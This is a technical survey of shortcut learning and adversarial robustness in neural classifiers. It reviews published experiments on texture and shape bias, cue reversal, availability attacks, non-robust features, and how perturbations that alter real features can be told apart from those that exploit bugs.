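Li and colleagues prove that any network with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has some shortcut relative to the core feature. This result is less alarming than it sounds because their definition of a feature admits any property with as many values as there are classes. The network's own answer is usually such a property, so nearly any mistake implies a shortcut. The measure is more informative when a person chooses the two features to compare.

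### Two separate axes

A feature can be core or shortcut, and it can be stable or unstable, in any combination.

| | Stable: no perturbation within the budget removes it | Unstable: a perturbation within the budget can erase or imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The outline of an object | A subtle texture that separates a malignant lesion from a harmless one |
| Shortcut | A background scene, such as a pasture | A faint high-frequency pattern, such as the noise of one hospital's scanner |

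If a hospital's scanner leaves a pattern that changes each pixel value by 2/255, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can erase the pattern or add it to another hospital's images. The attacker can do the same to an equally faint lesion texture, which a doctor would be right to use. A network that relied on the lesion texture would therefore do badly under attack even though it used the correct feature.

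The same feature can fall in a different row if the task or the conditions the network will meet change, and in a different column if the norm or the budget changes. For example, even an outline is unstable when the budget is large enough.

### Planted shortcuts

An availability attack deliberately puts unstable shortcuts into training data. It adds a faint perturbation to each image so that a network trained on the images learns little that is useful. One purpose is to stop companies from training on personal photographs without permission.

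In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined perturbations from four availability attacks that compute them in quite different ways. They gave each perturbation the label of its image and fitted a linear classifier to the perturbations alone. Its training accuracy was 91.5% for one attack and 100% for the other three, compared with 49.9% on the clean CIFAR-10 images. The perturbations were almost linearly separable, which made them much easier to classify than the images.

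To test whether this ease was enough, they generated perturbations without any optimisation. Their program assigns each class a random corner of a high-dimensional cube and draws a random point near that corner for each image in that class. It enlarges each of the point's coordinates into a block of 8 by 8 pixels, then scales the result to a typical change of 6/255 per pixel value. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image), classified 94.69% of clean test images correctly after training on clean images and 13.54% after training on the altered ones. Guessing gives 10%.

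These perturbations are shortcuts by the first definition, since they predict the label in training and are absent later. They are also unstable, because a budget of 8/255 is enough to cancel most of the pattern. This is the clearest case of shortcut reliance and instability occurring together, though people would not discover it by looking at the images. The case is artificial, because the cue was present in every training image and matched the label. When Yu and colleagues left a fifth of the images clean, the network no longer relied only on the planted cue, and its accuracy was 86.3%, almost the same as after training on the clean fifth alone (86.5%).

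### Predictivity and availability

The planted patterns predicted the label perfectly, but networks also rely on cues that predict it less well than the core feature does. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain this by separating two properties. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They built datasets in which they could set the two independently:

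1. Choose a label, +1 or −1.
2. Draw a core value and a shortcut value from bell curves centred on the positive side for one label and on the negative side for the other. The sign of the core value matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut value matches it at most as often.
3. Multiply each value by its own factor, spread it along its own random direction in an input of 100 numbers, and add the two together.
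4. Train a network on 3,200 such inputs, then record its decisions on a grid of 900 combinations of core and shortcut values.

A larger factor in step 3 makes a feature more available without adding information about the label. The reliance score runs from −1, if decisions follow only the core value, to 1, if they follow only the shortcut. Some use of the shortcut can be justified because the two values are correlated, so Hermann and colleagues define the shortcut bias as the model's reliance score minus that of a statistically optimal classifier.

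When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough factor, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Purely linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear function was enough to produce it.

Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule that a wide two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's factor and μ is the distance of its bell curves from zero. μ is 1.28 for a feature with a predictivity of 90% and 1.04 for one with 85%. A shortcut that is right 85% of the time therefore needs a factor only 1.24 times as large to have more influence than a core feature that is right 90% of the time. The rule does not give the size of the bias.

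In a version with pictures, the colours of a circle and a square carried the two values, and availability was the area of each shape. ResNet-18 was biased towards the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. This may partly explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which often fill more of a photograph than the object does. In a test with birds on land and water backgrounds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at classifying birds shown against the wrong background.

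Reliance on a shortcut also depends on how easy the core feature is to read. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026) studied models that generate sound for video, and varied how easy the relevant event was to read. The error on examples with a misleading shortcut was 263 times the ordinary error when the event was hard to read, and 2.7 times when it was easy.

Timing also affects reliance on shortcuts. Li and colleagues found that a network trained on coloured digits learned colour quickly and that the digit became dominant only later. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) proposes that a cue's reliability early in training affects later reliance on it in many kinds of model, not just convolutional networks.

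### Removing or reversing the cue

The most direct test of reliance on a shortcut is to break the link between the cue and the label and measure the change in accuracy. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) put a 4-by-4-pixel white patch into every training image, in a different position for each class. The trained networks were nearly perfect on test images with the patches and much less accurate on images without them. The drop was largest for vision transformers and smallest for convolutional networks. That order may not hold for other cues, because the cue here was the patch's position, and convolutional networks are designed in a way that makes position hard for them to use.

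Reversing a cue reveals more about a network's reliance on it than removing it does. A network that relies on a cue can only guess when the cue is removed, but it does worse than guessing when the cue is reversed. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) selected chest X-rays so that all the patients with enlarged hearts had front-to-back images and all the healthy ones had back-to-front images. They then tested the network on images with the reverse arrangement, without altering any pixels or diagnoses. Its accuracy was about 40%, compared with 97.9% on validation images with the original arrangement. Guessing would give about 50%, so the network relied more on the direction of the X-ray than on the heart.

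The same method works for text. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) trained two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. In the biased training sets, most negative sentences were in capitals and most positive ones in lower case. The table gives accuracy in per cent on sentences without this cue.

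| Model | No training sentences with the cue | 99% of training sentences with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 93.2 | 49.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 91.8 | 60.2 |

With two possible answers, 49.0% is no better than chance. Even when only 90% of the training sentences had the cue, Llama was 14.4 percentage points more accurate on sentences with the cue than on those without it.

### Changing one cue and counting decisions

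Accuracy on two test sets is an average over many images. A finer test changes the cue in a single image, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the decision changes:

cue sensitivity = (1/n) · #{ i : f(xᵢ with the cue) ≠ f(xᵢ without the cue) }

Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a small patch on the pictures of cars. Adding the patch to test pictures of other things changed the network's answer for 33.5% of them, compared with 1.2% for a matched network trained without the patch. They then trained the first network further on clean cars and on 50 counterexamples, which were pictures of other things that had the patch but kept their true labels. The share of answers changed by the patch fell to about 10.1%, and accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5%.

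The comparison value of 0.012 is essential because any edit covers some pixels, and an unstable network might change its answer because of the edit itself. Without the comparison, researchers could mistake general fragility for reliance on the patch. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses further controls: a sham edit, which runs the same editing procedure on the same region but preserves the cue, and edits that replace neighbouring regions or random regions of equal size.

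*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measured how much models that answer questions about images rely on misleading text written over the picture. Their reliance on this cue depended on how the text was drawn. Testing only one design could badly understate it, so the final measure averages over four designs.

Cue sensitivity resembles a stability test that allows only one perturbation, but that perturbation needn't be small. A 4-by-4 patch covers 48 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and can change each by far more than 8/255. A network could therefore have high robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and still change its prediction whenever the patch appears.

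### Texture against shape

The best-known cue test puts two conflicting features in one picture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, an image-generation technique, to make 1,280 pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either object, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while those of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, did so 22.1% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless, chose the shape in 81% of such answers.

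Many researchers took this result to mean that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that the score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, so a network that recognises the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose among all their classes, they recognised the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, so they gave neither answer for most of the pictures.

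In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead suppressed one feature at a time. They smoothed away texture, or cut the picture into squares and shuffled them. A 3-by-3 grid destroys the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as ears and wheels. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

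| | Texture smoothed | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

By this measure, ResNet-50 with basic training depends mostly on local shape. A network can favour texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still classify images without texture when shape is available, so the two experiments don't necessarily contradict each other. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, so part of the fall to 27.6% may come from those edges rather than the loss of shape.

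Whether texture is a shortcut depends on the task. Texture misleads a network shown an image of a cat with elephant skin, but it is a reasonable way to recognise a ploughed field from the air. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied on texture more than those trained on ordinary photographs or medical images.

### Noise in one region

A test can also target a region of the picture without naming a particular cue. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in which people had marked the outline of the object. They added random noise inside the outline, then separately outside it, and measured accuracy in both cases. If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the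 two, then

relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

The score is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. It is the gap between the two accuracies divided by the largest gap possible at their average. If accuracy is 0.9 with background noise and 0.6 with object noise, the score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If the accuracies are 0.65 and 0.35, the gap is the same but the score is 0.3, because the largest possible gap is 1.

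Most models were on average more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise in the background, but in many photographs background noise did more damage. The score also varied with the training method, and among ResNets it was lower after adversarial training. This result is relevant to whether training for stability reduces reliance on shortcuts.

The test measures reliance only indirectly, because random noise hides information but also adds a pattern that the network may not have seen before. A network could be sensitive to that pattern in the background without using backgrounds to choose labels. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) avoids added noise by masking the image so that only the object or only the shortcut remains. ResNet-18 relied more on background and colour shortcuts when they were more strongly correlated with the label in training.

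### Probes inside the network

The remaining tests use the network's activations. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in capitals, from the representation at one layer. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains that information, but the network's decision may not depend on it.

Singh therefore fitted two probes at each layer, one for the sentiment and one for the cue, and measured the absolute cosine similarity between their weight vectors. If the two directions are nearly parallel, moving the representation along the cue's direction also moves it along the task's. In the last evaluation of the capitals experiment, the similarity was 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma. In a second experiment, the cue was a prefix, "Speaker 1" for positive sentences and "Speaker 2" for negative ones. Probes could easily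 detect the prefix, but the similarity was below 0.01 for both models.

Singh concludes that a cue does harm when its direction aligns with the task's. The prefix results only partly support this. Gemma kept 84.2% accuracy without the prefix, but Llama was about 30 percentage points less accurate without it than with it, even though the similarity between the two directions was near zero. The probes also used only 100 sentences, in representations of more than a thousand dimensions, so the directions may be imprecise. For both reasons, a low similarity is not enough to rule out reliance on the cue.

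*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tests models that control robots by giving them an instruction that conflicts with a visual cue. It then measures whether the model's representation is closer to the average representation for the instructed task or to the one for the cue. Across 21 combinations of model and camera arrangement, this measure correlated strongly with shortcut behaviour.

### Knowing the cue in advance

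An attack can find a damaging perturbation without anyone guessing what the network has learned, but a cue test requires someone to first suspect a particular cue and find a way to change or label it. Zhang and colleagues state this limit for their patch test, which can confirm an error specified in advance but can't discover an unknown one.

Some methods need less information about the shortcut. Region noise requires only the outline of the object, though it would count a shortcut on the object itself, such as a company logo on a lorry, as part of the object. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, look for shortcuts that people can't see, such as signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan. They train a second network to predict the suspected attribute and a third to do the original task on balanced data. Then they rank the regions of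 the image by how much they matter to each of the three networks. If the ranking for the network under test is similar to the ranking for the attribute predictor, the two networks may be using the same cue. This method requires a named attribute and labels for it, but not the cue's location.

A network that passes a test for reliance on grass may still rely on another shortcut feature, such as fences. An adversarial attack can find a change to the input that alters the network's decision, but it doesn't identify which feature changed.

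## Robust and non-robust features

According to the theory of non-robust features, adversarial attacks often change a network's answer by altering a real pattern in the data, one that helps predict the label but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. If this is right, attacks would be a good way to discover unsuspected features that a network relies on.

### Nine hundred weak features

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) described an artificial problem in which this happens. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

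Suppose p is 0.95, d is 900 and η is 0.1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has the same mean, 0.1y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√900 ≈ 0.033. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

If an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2, shifting every weak feature by that amount against the label moves their mean from 0.1y to −0.1y. The average then predicts the label correctly only about 0.1% of the time. No single feature looks odd, since 0.2 is a fifth of its ordinary spread. The arithmetic is the same as for the linear horse classifier, but here each weight is justified because each weak feature carries some information about the label.

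The strong feature alone gives an accuracy of 95% with or without the attack, since a change of 0.2 can't turn 1 into −1. A more accurate classifier has to use the weak features, which makes it less robust. The strong feature is misleading on 5% of inputs, so a classifier with a clean accuracy of 99% errs on at most a fifth of those inputs. The attacker reverses the weak features on the other 95%, which makes each of them look like an unattacked input of the other class with a misleading strong feature. The classifier gets the attacked input right only if it would have got that unattacked input wrong, which happens at most a fifth of the time. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in general, a clean accuracy of 1 − δ limits robust accuracy to δp/(1 − p).

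They also prove that, with slightly stronger weak features, standard training gives a linear classifier a clean accuracy above 99% but a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training makes the same classifier rely on the strong feature, which gives it 95% on both measures. Classifiers trained on separate samples all learn to use the weak features, so the same perturbation fools them all. This may explain why perturbations transfer between networks, as Szegedy and colleagues observed.

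### Definitions

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, generalised the idea and tested it on photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

average over (x, y) of [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

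It is γ-robustly useful if the same holds under the worst allowed perturbation of each input:

average over (x, y) of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. The table applies the definitions to the example above.

| Feature | Usefulness without an attack | Usefulness at a budget of 0.2 |
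|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| One weak feature | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Average of the 900 weak features | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The average is the most useful of these features, but it is also the most harmful under attack because it becomes evidence for the wrong label. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the perturbation budget. With a budget of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the average would keep a usefulness of 0.47 under attack and count as robust.

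Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes with bell-shaped distributions to explain why a predictive feature might be fragile. Suppose one measurement averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and another averages +0.1 or −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The second separates the classes better relative to its spread, so the most accurate classifier gives it 40 times as much weight as the first. But a change of 0.2 moves an input from the centre of one class to the centre of the other on the second measurement, and hardly matters on the first. The fragility comes from a mismatch between the scale on which the data vary and the norm that limits the attacker. Adversarial training finds the same class centres but overestimates the noise in both measurements, which mainly reduces the weight of the second.

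### The argument and the rebuilt datasets

The argument that instability comes from such features has four premises:

1. Standard training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the feature is stable.
2. Ordinary image datasets contain features that predict the label but are fragile.
3. Networks with standard training learn to use these features.
4. Attacks succeed by altering them.

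If all four are true, a better optimiser or network design would not be enough to remove instability, because the network is doing what training asked of it. The first premise follows from the usual loss, which contains no term for stability. The others need evidence, and Ilyas and colleagues looked for it by changing the training images while leaving the training method alone. They built what they call a robust dataset from CIFAR-10 as follows:

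1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and take the representation φ just before its final layer.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random.
3. Change the random image by gradient descent, without a budget, until its representation is close to φ(x).
4. Add the result to the new dataset with the label y.

The starting image is random, so its content has no connection with y. In principle, the only features of the new image that predict y are therefore those that the adversarially trained network uses, provided the search in step 3 doesn't change any others. Running the same procedure with a network that had standard training produces a non-robust dataset for comparison. Its images still look like the random starting images, so a person would think the labels were wrong.

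They then trained new networks on each dataset and tested them on the original test images. Results are accuracies in per cent, and perturbation budgets are measured in the ℓ2 norm.

| Training | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
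| Standard, non-robust dataset | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

The last row supports the second and third premises. A network trained on images whose visible content had nothing to do with their labels learned to classify real photographs. This also worked when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to make the images, so the images don't merely encode that network's weights.

Training on the robust dataset gave a network some stability without adversarial training, which suggests that the data are partly responsible for instability. The amount of stability is less certain. Ilyas and colleagues ran up to 2,500 steps of PGD and saw little further loss of accuracy, but PGD can overestimate robustness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and at first reported a robust accuracy of only 3.65% at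 a budget of 0.5. In a later version of the paper, they give 18.93%, close to the figure Ilyas and colleagues reported, and note that the choice of data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to training images) can make a large difference.

### Relabelled images

The fourth premise concerns the perturbations themselves. To test it, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on nothing but attacked images:

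1. Train a network on the original images in the standard way.
2. For each image, choose a target class, either at random or by always taking the next class on the list.
3. Perturb the image with PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

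The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The simplified ImageNet groups some of the original classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the most surprising. In CIFAR-10, "deer" follows "cat" and "dog" follows "deer", so the new training set contains pictures of cats labelled "deer" and deer labelled "dog". The new network still labelled 43.7% of the test images correctly, whereas a network that learned from the visible animals would call real deer "dog" and get nearly every test image wrong. The simplest explanation is that the perturbations added to the cats resemble something in pictures of real deer.

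Several researchers questioned this explanation in comments that *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, published together in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) argued that the perturbations might contain traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. When labels are random, cats and dogs are equally common under each label, so the original values average out to zero and the shifts leave images labelled "cat" with an average of 0.1. A linear classifier that Goh trained on ten provably stable features reached 23.5% test accuracy on the randomly labelled data, so leakage explains part of that result. On the next-class data it reached 6.81%, less than guessing would give, because a shift of 0.1 can't outweigh an original value of 1 that points to the wrong label. The next-class result is therefore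 better evidence for the original explanation.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), another of Goh's comments, shows that a feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust even if its fragile part is useless. Such a feature could be the sum of a useful, stable measurement, such as an animal's outline, and a fragile pattern unrelated to the class. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this. But attacking such a feature would change only the useless part, and a network trained on the relabelled images would then learn nothing about real ones, whereas the networks in their experiment did learn to classify real images.

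Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network trained on unaltered images, all of them mislabelled, can learn to classify real test images. Wallace therefore sees the relabelled experiment as one case of learning from errors. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) suggest that a mediocre classifier might label any green picture "frog", and that a new network trained on those labels would learn to associate green with frogs. That association often holds, so the new network does better than chance. They see the same process in their own experiment, where wrong labels also pass on features that help with real images. The reply is convincing, but a green background is visible and quite stable, so learning from wrong labels shows only that the features are useful. The evidence that they are also fragile comes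 from the small size of the perturbations.

### Attacks that teach nothing about the data

A more serious objection is that an attack can succeed without using any such feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one particular network and no others. The attack uses ten further networks, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and looks for a perturbation with a low value of

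L(target network, x + δ, target class) + average of L(other networks, x + δ, true class)

The first term is low when the target network makes the chosen mistake, and the second is low when the other ten networks still classify the image correctly. The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The last two columns show results for a new network trained on attacked images, each labelled with the next class. A network that learned only the visible content would assign every test image to the next class. All figures are percentages.

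| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a freshly trained network | New network gives the true label | New network gives the next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target network almost every time, but a new network trained on them learned nothing about the target classes. The perturbations seem to exploit accidental properties of one network's weights, which Nakkiran calls bugs. Even with PGD, the new network followed the visible content more often than the perturbations. With a larger ℓ2 attack, it followed the perturbations more often, predicting the true label 33.2% of the time and the next label 27.3%. A network can evidently learn fragile features when the visible content contradicts them, but whether it follows them more often than the visible content depends on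 the attack.

Instability can also arise when the data contain no fragile pattern. In a second example from Nakkiran, every image is all black or all white, apart from slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, and a simple linear classifier withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The same network had been stable after one pass through the data. To fit the wrong labels, it had to give different answers to nearly identical images, so its output had to change very steeply. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points to another cause within the network, which is that a layer stores more features than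 it has dimensions.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues say that they never meant to claim that all adversarial perturbations exploit features, and the original paper has a footnote to that effect. They claim that networks would still be vulnerable if every bug were removed. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this weaker claim, but they mean that the fourth premise is true of only some attacks.

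### Features that other training methods ignore

Li and colleagues accept that non-robust features help a classifier and ask whether they are useful for anything else. They built robust and non-robust datasets and trained encoders on them in four ways, one with labels and three without. Of the three without labels, contrastive learning trains the encoder to give two altered versions of one image similar representations, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove noise. The researchers then trained a linear head with labels on each encoder and measured its accuracy on normal test images.

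The table shows this accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a fraction of what the same method achieves when trained on the original images.

| Dataset | With labels | Contrastive | Masked images | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| Non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the fractions for the non-robust dataset were 0.645 with labels and 0.074 to 0.141 without. Attacks transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even if the networks had the same architecture, but transferred well between different architectures trained with labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, not "real" features.

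The low scores can be explained by how faint the non-robust features are. In the non-robust dataset, the visible content comes from a random image and only a faint pattern matches the label. Representing that pattern does little to help an encoder trained without labels, since the visible content matters much more for filling in a patch or removing noise. Any faint feature would probably score low, however well it predicted the class. Li and colleagues also use "shortcut" in a different sense from the one adopted earlier, since they changed the training method and not the source of the data. When the encoder was trained with labels, the non-robust features still predicted the labels of ordinary test images. The experiment shows that these features are specific to classification, so they can explain less about encoders trained in other ways, but it doesn't refute the second premise for classifiers.

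### Telling features from bugs

If some attacks alter features of the data and others exploit bugs, it would help to know how common each kind is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimate this by asking whether other copies of the network react to the same perturbation. For each network under attack, they train four more with the same architecture and procedure but different random starting weights, and average the class probabilities that the four produce. The idea is that the copies share whatever the data taught them, but not the accidents of one training run. For an image x of one class and a perturbed version x + δ that the attacked network assigns to another, the score is

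JSΔ = JS(ensemble output for x, ensemble output for x + δ) / average JS between ordinary images of the two classes

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the ensemble's outputs for ordinary cats and ordinary dogs differ by 0.8 on average. If perturbing a cat towards "dog" moves the ensemble's output by 0.8, the score is 1, and the perturbation changes the output as much as replacing the cat with a dog typically would. If the output moves by 0.04, the score is 0.05 and the perturbation is probably a bug of the attacked network.

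In one of two checks that this score separates features from bugs, Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelled experiment on CIFAR-10. Training on ordinary PGD images gave test accuracies of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with next-class targets. Training on images from Nakkiran's kind of attack, which leaves the ensemble's answers unchanged, gave 11.3% and 7.8%, roughly the accuracy of guessing.

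The second check used random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, all of which the network had seen in training. A network trained this way should learn features that survive such changes, so a perturbation that alters those features should survive them too. When Crawford and colleagues applied the changes to images attacked with ordinary PGD, 95.1% kept the target label. Of the images attacked with perturbations that don't transfer, only 3.9% kept the target label, and 85.7% went back to their true label.

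They then scored successful PGD attacks on three ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table shows the percentage of these attacks that scored below 0.10, which are the most likely to be bugs. The robust accuracies, also percentages, come from a single targeted attack, so better attacks would probably lower them.

| Network | ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy | Attacks scoring below 0.10 |
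|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1/255 | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| | 3/255 | 3.7 | 39.6 |
| | 5/255 | 0.7 | 14.5 |
| | 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial training | 5/255 | 78.8 | 42.8 |
| | 8/255 | 61.6 | 36.6 |
| | 16/255 | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| | 32/255 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Standard training on a robust dataset | 3/255 | 42.2 | 40.3 |
| | 5/255 | 9.3 | 30.9 |
| | 8/255 | 2.0 | 9.6 |

Most successful attacks on the standard network at 1/255 look like bugs, but almost none do at 8/255. The adversarially trained network shows the same shift at much larger budgets. Bugs apparently need smaller perturbations, while an attack with a larger budget tends to alter features, because features shape the gradients it follows. Bugs still exist at 8/255, even though PGD rarely finds them. Nakkiran's attack found them for 98.6% of images at that budget.

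Crawford and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network to keep its loss low under small worst-case changes to its weights. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, SAM raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and lowered the share of low-scoring attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the smallest perturbation that altered the features shared with the ensemble averaged 0.013 with or without SAM, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. A network can therefore become more stable at small budgets while the features it relies on remain just as easy to alter.

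The score is more reliable as evidence of a bug than as evidence that a perturbation alters a feature of the data, because networks with the same architecture and training procedure may share faults as well as features. A perturbation that exploits a shared fault would get a high score. The relabelled experiment partly guards against mistaking such a fault for a feature, since a network would be unlikely to learn to recognise real deer from a fault alone. Crawford and colleagues expect that features and bugs form a continuum, and that the method could fail where training runs differ a lot.

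### Entangled features

The last rows of the table show a problem for the original argument. If the robust dataset contained only robust features, a network trained on it should not learn fragile ones. Yet at a budget of 8/255, standard training on this dataset gives a robust accuracy of only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues found a smaller gap, but they used a much weaker attack, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

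Li and colleagues had found a similar gap and taken it as a sign that the data are not the only source of instability. Bugs could be another source, since nothing in the robust dataset prevents them, but only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 score below 0.10, so most of them seem to alter features. Crawford and colleagues then used the network trained on the robust dataset to build another dataset by the same procedure. If this network had learned robust features, the search would have visibly changed the starting images. The new images mostly still looked like the starting images, as in a non-robust dataset, so the network had learned fragile features from images that were supposed to contain none.

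They explain this by entanglement, an idea from earlier work. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) distinguishes fragile features that respond to small parts of visible objects, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose, from those that respond to unrelated quirks of the dataset. If many fragile features are of the first kind, adding a dog to a picture also adds the small details those features respond to, such as its nose.

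To test for entanglement, Springer and colleagues trained networks on images relabelled so that only non-robust features were useful, then tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. Without entanglement, the networks should do no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, networks trained with random targets scored between 21.4% and 23.4%, depending on the robustness of the network used to rebuild the images. Some of this accuracy could come from leakage of the kind Goh described. With fixed target classes, which make the robust features misleading, the scores were only 11.1% to 14.3%. The evidence was clearer on a small, nine-class version of ImageNet, where fixed targets gave 21.8% to 24.4% and guessing gives about 11%. Springer and colleagues regard the fixed-target results as a lower bound, because the robust features led the networks towards wrong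 answers.

Entanglement weakens the claim that a dataset contains two separable sets of features. The texture of a dog's nose can contribute to a stable decision if the network combines it with many other parts of the dog, and to an unstable decision if the network gives it too much weight. Nakkiran had made the related point that, under the definition, every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on all real data and differs only on perturbed inputs, so the data can't determine which of the two a network will learn. The second premise still holds in a weaker form, which is that ordinary images contain patterns that a network can turn into predictive but fragile features.

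A successful attack can mean that the network relies on a predictive pattern or that it has a bug. To tell which, one has to check whether the perturbation also fools retrained copies of the network, or whether a new network can learn from it. Even a perturbation that passes both checks may have altered a core feature rather than a shortcut. A cat's whiskers and the noise of one hospital's scanner can both be predictive and fragile, and perturbations of either would pass, because both features predict the labels of test images from the same source. Identifying the shortcut requires images gathered under other conditions, such as scans from another hospital.

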